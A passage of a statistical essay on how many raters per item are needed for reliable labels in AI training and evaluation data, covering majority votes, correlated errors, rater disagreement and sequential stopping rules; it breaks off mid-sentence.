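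Karger and colleagues proved that this dependence on the target and on the quality of the crowd is not specific to majority voting. They define q as the average of (2p − 1)² across raters, which equals 2A − 1 when all raters are equally accurate. Reducing the share of wrong labels to ε requires a number of judgments per item proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε). For the least favourable crowd with a given q, no method of assigning items or combining verdicts can reduce that number by more than a constant factor.

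The constants in their proofs are too loose for budgeting. With q at 0.4 and a target of 99 percent, they prove that the worst case requires at least about 5 judgments per item, and that about 424 are enough for their own method on a large set of items. The table's figure of 11, which lies between these, comes from assuming a specific kind of crowd.

Low agreement usually increases the number of raters needed more than a strict target does. If 99 percent of labels must be correct, a fall in agreement from 70 to 60 percent raises the number of raters from 11 to 25. Keeping agreement at 70 percent and raising the target to 99.9 percent increases it only to 19. Starting from 80 percent agreement, either a ten-point fall in agreement or the same stricter target raises the number from 7 to 11. Below 60 percent agreement, the number rises quickly. At the 56 percent agreement that *STATe-of-Thoughts*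 found for persuasiveness, even 95 percent correct labels would take 21 raters, and this assumes that persuasiveness has right answers, which it may not.

This steepness also makes a small pilot risky. If a 100-item pilot shows 70 percent agreement, with a 9-point margin of error, the panel needed for 99 percent correct labels could be anywhere from 7 to 23 raters. A 400-item pilot narrows the range to 9 to 15. If two people rate each item, the larger pilot requires 600 more judgments, while two unnecessary raters on each of 5,000 items would add 10,000.

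### A test with three labelers

The summarization study allows a rough check of the model. Stiennon and colleagues had several labelers judge some of the comparisons in the training data, then measured how often the labels matched the researchers' own choices. A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the most common verdict of three labelers agreed with them 77 percent.

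The researchers also make mistakes, so the model has to predict agreement with a fallible judge. Labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, which implies an accuracy of 83.2 percent. They agreed with the researchers at the same rate, so the researchers' accuracy comes out at 83.2 percent too. A majority of three such labelers is right 92.5 percent of the time. It matches a researcher when both are right or both are wrong:

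0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168 = 0.782

The model predicts 78 percent agreement, and the team observed 77 percent. With five labelers, the model predicts 81 percent. No number of labelers could raise agreement above 83 percent, because even a perfect label would differ from a researcher's whenever the researcher was wrong. On this model, the improvement from 72 to 77 percent is close to half of what was possible.

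The result is evidence that the labelers' mistakes were at least partly independent, and that their disagreement did not come almost entirely from items where everyone was guessing. With the earlier split of 94 percent agreement on the easy half and 50 percent on the hard half, a majority of three would have agreed with the researchers only 73 percent of the time, rather than 77 percent. The evidence is modest because Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the 77 percent, and their other figures for agreement with researchers have standard errors of 2 or 3 points.

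A milder mixture fits at least as well as the simple model. If agreement were 84 percent on half the items and 60 percent on the rest, the prediction would be 76.7 percent. Getting 99 percent correct labels takes 9 labelers if all items are equally hard, but 19 with the mixture, because almost all of the remaining errors are on the harder half. A check with three labelers can't distinguish the two models, so it offers little support for the larger numbers in the table.

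The check also can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers share. They probably share some, because the researchers trained the labelers.

### When raters give scores

Many tasks ask for a score, such as a rating from 1 to 5, and the developer then averages the scores. For averages, the equivalent of the binomial calculation is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

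r_k = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of one rater, which is the expected correlation between two raters' scores for the same items. r_k is the reliability of an average of k raters, which is the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of k raters.

*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) used the formula to plan a test of how creatively AI models complete unfinished drawings. It started from an existing collection of 11,075 human drawings, with a median of eight creativity ratings per drawing from a pool of 50 raters. The reliability of one rater was 0.39, so the formula gives a reliability of 8 × 0.39 / (1 + 7 × 0.39), or 0.84, for eight raters.

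The formula can also be solved for the number of raters. To reach a target reliability R,

k = R / (1 − R) × (1 − r₁) / r₁

rounded up. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender wanted a reliability of at least 0.75, which makes the first factor 3. Their pilot, with 30 drawings, put the reliability of one rater at 0.33, and that would have meant seven raters per drawing. Because the pilot was small, they used the lower end of its margin of error, 0.21, and hired twelve.

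Using more than seven raters turned out to be wise. If one rater's reliability had been 0.33, twelve raters should have reached 0.85, but the full study reached only 0.80. This implies that one rater's reliability was about 0.25, in which case seven raters would have reached 0.70 and missed the target.

A reliability of 0.80 means that the panel's average should correlate at about 0.89, the square root of 0.80, with the average from an unlimited number of similar raters. It doesn't mean that 80 percent of the scores are right. If those raters all overrate elaborate drawings, the panel's average scores for those drawings will also be too high.

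A simpler approach is to estimate how much the average rating would change with different raters. For *SHOE* (2026), five people rated the similarity of 500 pairs of human actions with objects on a scale from 0 to 4. Their scores for the same pair had a standard deviation of about 0.76. The standard error of an average of k ratings is the standard deviation divided by √k, so with five raters it was 0.34.

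*SHOE* treats this error as small enough to detect meaningful differences. It is small enough to detect large ones, but the standard error of the gap between two averages is about 0.48, so two pairs have to differ by almost a full point before the gap is clearly more than noise. Halving the error would take 20 raters.

Adding raters improves a majority vote faster than it improves an average, because the result of a vote only has to be correct on a two-way choice. Its error rate falls by a roughly constant factor with each extra pair of raters, while the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of raters. If a developer only needs to know which of two answers is better, asking for precise scores may take more judgments than necessary.

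### What the numbers assume

The table of raters per item relies on four assumptions: equal skill, equal difficulty, independent mistakes and a right answer.

The assumption that raters are equally skilled matters least. If the developer draws raters at random for each item, converting their agreement rate to accuracy gives the pool's average accuracy, and the binomial formula works with that average. Suppose 63 percent of raters always know the answer and the rest toss a coin. Two raters will agree on 70 percent of items, their average accuracy is 81.6 percent, and a majority of eleven is right as often as the table indicates.

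When raters differ in skill, a majority vote wastes information because it counts the coin-tossers' votes as much as everyone else's. Karger and colleagues show that in the worst case, the number of judgments needed grows as 1/q² with majority voting but only as 1/q with a method that estimates each rater's reliability. In the example, q is 0.63, so weighting the votes by reliability could save a good many judgments.

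Unequal difficulty is a bigger problem, because the formula overstates average accuracy when some items are much harder than others. In the mixture of items with 94 and 50 percent agreement, raters are right about 73 percent of the time, but the formula gives 83 percent from the overall agreement. Varying difficulty also means that mistakes are not independent across the dataset. If one rater gets an item wrong, the item is probably hard, so the next rater is more likely to get it wrong too.

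People who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking. For example, two doctors in separate rooms may both trust an AI answer because it cites a study, not knowing that the study doesn't exist. When such shared errors are common, raters' judgments aren't independent, so the table's rater counts are too low, and for some items no number of raters would be enough.

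Habits that a rater carries from one item to the next can also raise the number of raters needed per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters per item make a statistical test reliable. For DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number of raters on one measure rose from 40 to 100 when the model included each rater's behaviour across items. These numbers are for a test on a whole dataset, so they can't replace the ones in the table.

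Finally, the jury theorem applies only if one of the two options is correct. Stiennon and colleagues give an example where this is doubtful. Labelers compared two summaries of a Reddit post by a woman who had grown up without her mother and was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One wrongly implied that she had doubts about trying on dresses, but it gave a better sense of the post. The other was accurate but missed the point. Four labelers preferred the first and three the second. More labelers would only show which summary most people prefer.

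In such cases, a developer may want to record how opinion divides instead of choosing a single label, and that takes a different number of raters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarisation among annotators improved little beyond 20 annotators per item.

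## When does another rater stop helping?

Another rater stops helping when the remaining mistakes are ones raters tend to share, or when the item has no settled answer. A developer can't identify either condition from the agreement rate, because very different datasets can have the same rate.

Two invented datasets each have 70 percent agreement between two raters. In the *noisy-rater dataset*, every rater has an 81.6 percent chance of labeling each item correctly, as assumed in the earlier table of raters per item. In the *coin-toss dataset*, all raters know the answer to 40 percent of the items and toss a coin on the other 60 percent. Two raters' tosses match half the time, so agreement is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent.

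A majority vote of eleven noisy raters gets 99.2 percent of labels right. With the coin-tossers, the majority gets 70 percent right regardless of the number of raters, because it is right on the 40 percent that everyone knows and on half of the rest.

A third judgment per item won't show which dataset the developer has. On a two-way choice, three raters either all agree or split two to one, and a two-to-one split always contains exactly one matching pair. The agreement rate between pairs therefore fixes how often all three agree, which is 55 percent of the time in both datasets. The datasets start to look different with four raters, and with five the difference is large:

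| Votes of five raters | Noisy-rater dataset, items in 400 | Coin-toss dataset, items in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 145 | 175 |
| 4 to 1 | 165 | 75 |
| 3 to 2 | 90 | 150 |

When one rater in five dissents, it suggests a slip on an item that has an answer, while a 3–2 split more often suggests that the item has none. Having five raters judge as few as 100 items would show about 41 lone dissenters if all disagreement came from slips, and about 19 if it all came from items without an answer. Real datasets probably fall in between, as the earlier check with three labelers suggested for the summarization data.

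Raters don't always split evenly on ambiguous items. If 60 percent of all possible raters prefer answer 1, a majority of 101 raters will pick it about 98 percent of the time. The label is very stable, but it only records which answer is more popular.

### When raters make the same mistake

Suppose that one item in ten in the noisy-rater dataset contains something misleading, such as a citation to a nonexistent study, and that raters are right on those items only 18.4 percent of the time. Two raters still agree on 70 percent of the misleading items, and the pattern of votes is the same as before for any number of raters. But a majority of eleven is now right on 89 percent of all items instead of 99 percent, and no number of raters can raise accuracy above 90 percent. To detect this drop in accuracy, the developer needs some items with answers from a source other than the raters.

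The usual way to describe shared error is with a correlation, ρ, between two raters' errors. It is 0 if one rater's errors are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they always make the same ones. Suppose raters give scores, each score has an error with variance σ², and every pair of raters has the same ρ. The average of n scores then has an error variance of

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average of m independent scores would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of raters*:

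effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ between raters is 0.2, eleven raters count as 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.2) = 11/3, or about 3.7 independent ones. As the number of raters grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation can count as more than 5.

| Raters | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
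| 11 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies the general problem for estimates whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. It shows that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. In the table, going from 11 to 25 raters at ρ = 0.2 adds the equivalent of about 0.6 of an independent rater.

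This ρ is different from the correlation in the Spearman–Brown formula, which is between raters' scores and so counts a shared mistake as reliability.

The effective number is exact for averaged scores under the assumptions above. For majority votes it is only a guide, because the same ρ can come from different patterns of error:

- In the dataset with misleading items, ρ is 0.19, which caps the effective number at about 5. Five independent raters with the same average accuracy, 75 percent, would produce a majority that is right 90 percent of the time. That happens to be the true ceiling, so here the guide works well.
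- In the coin-toss dataset, ρ is 0.29 and the cap is 3.5, which suggests that extra raters help a little. They don't help at all.
- If raters are 95 percent accurate on half the items and 55 percent accurate on the rest, ρ is 0.21, yet the vote has no ceiling. A majority of 101 raters is right on about 92 percent of items, and more raters would keep improving it.

Much of the recent evidence on correlated errors comes from AI judges, which can label thousands of items cheaply. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges choose between answers on preference pairs with trusted labels. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. The researchers warn that this count doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On 400 pairs, a panel of three leading models counted as only 1.4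 judges, but its majority was right 93.3 percent of the time. A mixed panel of eleven counted as 3.8 judges and was right 91.5 percent of the time, because many of its members were weaker.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested human labels on three datasets in which 100 annotators had labelled every item, mostly by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones across the datasets, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.16 to 0.08. Those values of ρ may be too low, because Kohli treated the majority label as correct, even if most annotators had misread the sentence in the same way. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from each item's 100, so the correlation reflects only how much the items differ in difficulty.

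Nine AI judges rating the same items counted as only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. On one of the datasets, all nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, but they contradicted the human majority on 9.1 percent of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02 percent. Unanimous agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks when the judges may share a blind spot. Experts who trained in the same specialty could share one too, though these figures don't measure how often. A developer can estimate ρ for its own experts by having several of them judge items with known answers and checking how often they miss the same ones.

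### What disagreement consists of

Shared mistakes mostly produce agreement, so they don't explain why raters split. HealthBench, the medical test set, has enough judgments to look for other explanations. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the written criterion accounted for 15.8 percent of the variance in its "met" and "not met" verdicts, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4 percent, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8 percent.

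The 2.4 percent means physicians are about equally strict. A physician's rate of "met" verdicts typically differs from the average by about 7 points. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points, so a developer would gain almost nothing by replacing the harshest and most lenient graders.

The statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the 81.8 percent residual includes both disagreement about the same case and differences between cases on which the physicians agreed, such as one answer that plainly met a criterion and another that plainly didn't. The 22.5 percent rate of split cases gives a rough estimate of each part. If every case had two graders, splits would contribute half that rate, 0.1125, to a total variance of 0.181, or about 62 percent of it. Subtracting the 2.4 percent for strictness leaves about 60 of the 81.8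 points as disagreement about the same case and about 22 as differences between cases.

That disagreement was hard to predict. Given one split case and one unanimous case, a model using features such as word count picked out the split case 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that used the meaning of the text did no better than guessing. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference, since physicians split on 13.4 percent of cases whose prompts had it and 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty. But missing context, which a developer can supply, did raise disagreement. HealthBench gives a developer little help in deciding in advance which items need more raters.

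Preference data has more visible causes. Zhang and colleagues sorted split items from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten overlapping categories:

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
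| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Factual errors and garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that style, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75 percent of disagreements between raters. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters differed over whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one was better. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other began to act like one.

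That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentage makes it seem. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the items instead of asking the raters, and they agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. They also classified only items that had split. Two chatbot answers often differ in length, so an item that split because one rater was careless could still look like a dispute about length. Classifying some unanimous items the same way would show how much more common each difference is among the splits.

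### Raters who disagree with themselves

Two people with identical preferences would still sometimes disagree, because people change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their comparisons made the same choice 68 percent of the time. Suppose a rater has a fixed preference and reports it correctly 80 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. That rater would give the same verdict twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. Two such raters with the same preference would also agree 68 percent of the time. This much inconsistency could by itself produce agreement in the usual range of 60 to 80 percent.

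The 68 percent figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. People repeated 73.9 percent of their strong preferences and 58.6 percent of their slight ones. A higher rate for strong preferences is expected, but the groups are small enough that chance could explain the gap.

Experts change their minds too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. When the cells were atypical, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. HealthBench has no repeat gradings, so nobody can say how much of its unexplained disagreement comes from physicians who would have answered differently on another day.

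In other tasks, individual raters are consistent over time but still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Yet Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Staying within one point is a loose test of consistency, but the results suggest that these annotators had stable standards that differed from person to person.

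Giving raters the same item more than once is the most direct way to tell inconsistent raters from consistent ones with different standards, but researchers rarely do it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported whether annotators agreed with themselves.

A larger panel averages out changes of mind if they are random, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they are partly systematic. The researchers examined ratings of how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

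The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The lower ratings would remain no matter how many annotators with the same mix of habits were hired.

The choice of annotators therefore matters, but the consistent ones aren't necessarily right. An annotator who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will have a high average and will look consistent, because the scale leaves little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

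More raters therefore have different effects on different kinds of disagreement:

| Source of disagreement | Effect of adding raters |
|---|---|
| A random slip or change of mind | Cancels it |
| One rater stricter than the others | Cancels it, if each item gets a random selection of raters |
| One rater's unusual reaction to a particular case | Cancels it, leaving the typical verdict of the pool |
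| Different tastes, or different readings of the prompt | Finds the most popular one |
| A mistake or bias that most raters share | Makes the wrong label more certain |

### Do experts and crowd workers want different things?

If experts apply a standard that crowd workers don't, a developer who hires only crowd workers also can't reach the experts' answer by hiring more of them, because a larger crowd will converge on the crowd's answer.

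Jha looked for such a difference in the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The two pairs named opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these items, which seems like a lot given that each pair was unanimous.

But chance alone can make unanimous pairs contradict each other. Suppose all four raters come from the noisy-rater dataset. Any two of them are both right on 66.6 percent of items and both wrong on 3.4 percent, so a unanimous pair is right 95.2 percent of the time and wrong 4.8 percent. Two unanimous pairs then name opposite winners with probability

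2 × 0.952 × 0.048 ≈ 0.09

This rate, which comes from a single pool with no difference between experts and crowd, almost exactly matches the observed rate. In the coin-toss dataset, the rate would be even higher, about 14 percent.

That calculation leaves out ties, which MultiPref allowed, but including them leads to the same result. Imagine one pool whose raters pick the better answer 65 percent of the time, the worse answer 16 percent and a tie 19 percent:

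| | Single imagined pool | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 48% | 49.9% (experts) |
| Unanimous pairs name opposite winners | 9% | 9.2% |
| Unanimous pairs differ in any way, ties included | 23% | 23.6% |

Jha calls 9.2 percent a floor, because items on which both pairs are unanimous are probably easier than average. That may well be true of how often the two pools' labels conflict, but those conflicts are evidence of different standards only if they are more frequent than noise would produce. Jha found a similar rate, 8.5 percent, between MT-Bench's authors and the experts they recruited. At MT-Bench's agreement rate, noise would produce about 3 percent if each side had two raters per item and about 13 percent if each had one, so we can't tell from the 8.5 percent figure whether those two groups' standards differ either.

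A better test compares agreement across pools with agreement within them. On a two-way choice, if the experts agree with each other at rate E, the crowd workers at rate W, and an expert agrees with a crowd worker at rate X, then with independent judgments

(E + W)/2 − X = average of (share of experts preferring answer 1 − share of crowd workers preferring it)²

If the pools have the same preferences, the right-hand side is zero no matter how noisy the raters are. MultiPref contains the judgments needed to run a version of this test.

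Jha's results with AI judges are better evidence of some difference between the crowd and the experts. Three models matched the crowd majority more often than the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Equal noise in both pools would not favour either majority. But the crowd workers may have been more consistent, which would make their majority easier to match even if they had the same standards as the experts.

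### Should a developer keep the disagreement?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to seek a single label when raters have different values. A majority vote discards the minority's view, and Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one answer about as decisively when raters were split as when they agreed. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training a small set of reward models instead. If 70 percent of annotators prefer answer 1, reward models with 70 percent of the total weight should prefer it too. A company could use the set to offer users several kinds of answer, or to choose the kind that suits a particular user.

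This approach works best if each annotator has a real and stable preference, as Halpern and colleagues assume in their model. In the noisy-rater dataset, 18 percent of raters would choose the wrong answer to each item by mistake, and a set of reward models that matched the votes would treat those mistakes as a minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues raise the related objection that developers should check whether the answers they collected are preferences at all before deciding how to represent a range of preferences.

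Vote shares also don't show who disagrees. If 30 percent of raters dissent on each of two items, the dissenters could be the same people or mostly different people. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same shares, so they try only to match the shares, not to recover the groups behind them.

Estimating the share of raters who would give a single item a particular label also takes many judgments. When opinion is split almost evenly, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 raters. With two raters, the only possible results are 0, 50 and 100 percent.

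The case for keeping the split is much weaker for tasks with a right answer. If seven doctors think a dose is safe for a child and three think it is dangerous, a system that calls the dose safe 70 percent of the time doesn't reflect anyone's values. The split is a useful reason to check the dose, but the final label should state whether it is safe. Halpern and colleagues themselves accept that a common standard may exist for goals such as safety.

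A developer therefore has to decide what the labels are for before collecting them. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *prescriptive* labelling, which enforces one interpretation of the task, from *descriptive* labelling, which measures how interpretations vary. It also warns that disagreement can come from a badly designed task. In the study, experts wanted to assign each persuasive sentence in commercial documents to a single category, such as cost or safety, but nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. Extra raters could show which category was most popular for such a sentence, but they would still have to choose one answer when more than one was correct.

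Many preference items combine a question of accuracy with a question of preference. An answer can be too long for some readers and also contain a false statement, so a rater choosing the better answer overall must weigh length against accuracy. A developer could ask separately whether each answer is accurate and which one the rater prefers, then record a single label for accuracy and the vote split for preference.

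## Can stopping rules and weighted votes save judgments?

A developer who wants one label per item can buy more judgments for some items than for others. If the items have right answers, stopping once raters clearly favor one side roughly halves the judgments needed for 99 percent correct labels. Giving skilled raters' votes more weight can save even more in a mixed crowd, but saves little in a small group of similar experts.

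The simplest stopping rule asks two raters and brings in a third only if they disagree. When the first two agree, a third vote can't change the majority, so the labels are exactly the ones that three raters would have produced. Every item takes two judgments, and a share 1 − A of items takes one more:

judgments per item = 2 + (1 − A)

At 70 percent agreement, using a third rater only when the first two disagree takes an average of 2.3 judgments per item instead of 3, and the same 91.1 percent of labels are right. Most of the errors are on the disputed items. Out of 100 items, the first two raters agree on 70, and 3.4 of those labels are wrong. The third rater decides the other 30 and gets 5.5 wrong, so the error rate is 18 percent on disputed items and 5 percent on the rest.

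Larger panels can stop early too. A panel of eleven can stop as soon as six raters have given the same verdict, because the other five can't overturn it. At 70 percent agreement, this takes 7.3 judgments on average.

### Stopping at a lead

Waiting for six matching verdicts still uses more judgments than easy items need. If the first four raters all pick answer 1, that answer is already 99.7 percent likely to be right, assuming as before that raters are equally skilled, items are equally difficult and mistakes are independent.

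Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) sets out a general method for deciding when to stop collecting data. Applied to labels, it starts with even odds between the two answers. Each verdict for answer 1 multiplies the odds of that answer by p/(1 − p), where p is rater accuracy, and each verdict for answer 2 divides them by the same ratio. When raters agree 70 percent of the time, p is 0.816 and the ratio is 4.44. Opposite verdicts cancel, so only the lead matters, and a vote of 10 to 6 is as convincing as a vote of 4 to 0.

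Suppose doctors compare two answers about a drug interaction, and the developer stops when one answer leads by four votes:

| Judgment | Verdict | Lead of answer 1 | Odds for answer 1 | Probability that answer 1 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer 1 | 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 81.6% |
| 2 | answer 1 | 2 | 19.7 to 1 | 95.2% |
| 3 | answer 2 | 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 81.6% |
| 4 | answer 1 | 2 | 19.7 to 1 | 95.2% |
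| 5 | answer 1 | 3 | 87.6 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 6 | answer 1 | 4 | 389 to 1 | 99.7% |

With a required lead of k votes, the probability e that the label is wrong is

e = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

The average number of judgments follows from how fast the lead grows. Each judgment moves the lead one vote towards the right answer with probability p and one vote away with probability 1 − p, a gain of 2p − 1 on average. The final lead is k votes for the right answer, or k votes for the wrong one with probability e, which averages k(1 − 2e) in favour of the right answer. Dividing the distance by the speed gives

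average judgments = k(1 − 2e) / (2p − 1)

For a lead of four at 70 percent agreement, this is 4 × 0.995 / 0.632, or 6.3. The smallest leads that reach each target are:

| Agreement | Target | Fixed panel | Required lead | Average judgments | Labels right with the lead rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 7 | 3 | 3.9 | 99.8% |
| 70% | 99% | 11 | 4 | 6.3 | 99.7% |
| 60% | 99% | 25 | 5 | 11.0 | 99.2% |
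| 80% | 99.9% | 11 | 4 | 5.2 | 99.97% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 19 | 5 | 7.9 | 99.94% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 43 | 8 | 17.9 | 99.95% |

The rule saves 43 to 56 percent of judgments at the 99 percent target and 53 to 58 percent at 99.9 percent. For 5,000 items at 70 percent agreement and twenty minutes per judgment, getting 99 percent of labels correct would take about 10,500 expert hours instead of 18,300. According to *Quantum Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2020), no other test with the same error limits needs fewer observations on average, including tests that fix the number in advance.

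Because the lead must be a whole number, the next lower value may fall only slightly short of the target. At 70 percent agreement, a lead of three gives 98.9 percent correct labels with 4.6 judgments. A developer who accepts missing the 99 percent target by a tenth of a point saves another quarter of the judgments.

Experts can work in batches, which is faster than requesting one verdict at a time and wastes no judgments. A lead of four is only possible after an even number of votes, so the developer can ask four experts first and then two more at a time. At 70 percent agreement, 45 percent of items finish in the first batch, 71 percent by the sixth judgment and 92 percent by the tenth. The experts shouldn't see earlier votes, because the calculation treats their mistakes as independent.

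*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the same formulas to combine votes from an AI model on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves. The model voted on each move until one option led by three votes, and every move was correct.

This supports the theory, but in much easier conditions than expert labelling. The model usually made an error around once in a thousand votes, so most moves took only three votes. Some moves were harder than others. One took 18 rounds of voting, which would be practically impossible if every move had the average error rate. The first two votes on a move were also both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these double errors by discarding answers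 that were too long or badly formatted.

### Items that never settle

When raters are evenly split on an ambiguous item, the lead shifts back and forth, and it takes k² judgments on average for one label to get k votes ahead. That is 16 judgments for a lead of four and 64 for a lead of eight. Some items take far longer, and either label is still equally likely to win.

Items that raters can only guess at can use up the judgments saved on easy ones. In the earlier coin-toss dataset, raters know the answer to 40 percent of items and guess on the rest. If voting stops when one answer leads by four, the known items take 4 judgments each and the others take 16 on average, for an overall average of 11.2. The developer uses slightly more judgments than with a fixed panel of eleven and still gets only 70 percent of labels right.

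Nearly even splits also require many judgments when a developer only wants to know which answer is more popular. If 55 percent of raters prefer answer 1, finding that out with 99 percent confidence takes about 225 judgments on average, even when the lead required to stop is set for exactly that split. At 51 percent, it takes about 5,600. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* covers the general problem of deciding which side of a threshold an unknown probability is on. If the chance of error must stay below a fixed limit however close the probability is to the threshold, the expected number of steps is infinite when averaged over the possible probabilities.

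A cap on judgments solves the cost problem. Suppose the developer gives up on an item after ten judgments if neither answer leads by four:

| | Noisy-rater dataset | Coin-toss dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Average judgments per item | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Items that reach the cap unsettled | 8% | 33% |
| Labels right among settled items | 99.7% | 80% |

Both datasets have 70 percent agreement, but the developer can tell them apart by the share of items left unsettled. If far more than 8 percent of items reach the cap, many of them are probably harder than the formula assumes or have no right answer. The developer can send those items to a senior rater or record how the raters split.

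But the cap catches only about half of the ambiguous items. The others reach a lead of four by chance and get a label that looks as reliable as any other. The rule also can't catch shared errors. When an answer misleads most raters, the wrong label reaches the required lead just as quickly.

### When some items are harder

Real datasets mix easy and hard items, which makes stopping rules more useful but the required lead harder to choose. The earlier mixture has 84 percent agreement on half the items and 60 percent on the other half, or 72 percent overall. At that overall rate, the formula gives a lead of three and predicts 99.2 percent correct labels. The actual figure would be 97.3 percent, because a lead of three is weaker evidence on the hard items.

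Stopping at a lead of five would label 99.6 percent of items correctly. Easy items would take 6.1 judgments on average and hard ones 11.0, for an overall average of 8.5, compared with 19 for a fixed panel that reaches 99 percent. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which items are hard, because the rule automatically collects more judgments on them.

Karger and colleagues proved that adaptive assignment, which uses earlier verdicts to decide which items the next rater sees, brings no significant gain for the least favourable crowd. But their proof doesn't account for constant factors, so adaptive assignment could still halve the expert hours. They also modelled every item as equally difficult.

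*Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) drops the assumption that all items are equally difficult. It measures an item's clarity as λ = (2s − 1)², where s is the share of perfectly careful raters who would give the more popular answer. λ is 1 if all of them would and 1/16 if 62.5 percent would. When every item gets the same number of judgments, the number needed is proportional to 1/λ for the least clear item. With adaptive assignment, it is proportional to the average of 1/λ across items.

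Their method works in rounds. Each round collects a few judgments on every remaining item, permanently labels the items with a clear result, and sends the rest to a new round with more judgments per item. In a simulation, a third of the items had a λ of 1, a third 1/4 and a third 1/16. The largest value of 1/λ is 16 and the average is 7, so the theory predicts a saving by a factor of 16/7, or about 2.3. To reach an error rate of 0.2 percent, the fixed scheme took 360 judgments per item and the adaptive one took 180.

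These counts are so high because 70 percent of the simulated raters answered at random. The size of the saving is more relevant to experts than the counts, although the method uses advance knowledge of how difficulty varies across the dataset. Khetan and Oh treat the crowd's majority view as the right answer, so in their model extra judgments on unclear items always help in the long run.

### Weighting votes by skill

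So far every vote has counted equally. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, studied the best way to combine verdicts from people of different ability. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the raters judge independently, each vote should have the weight

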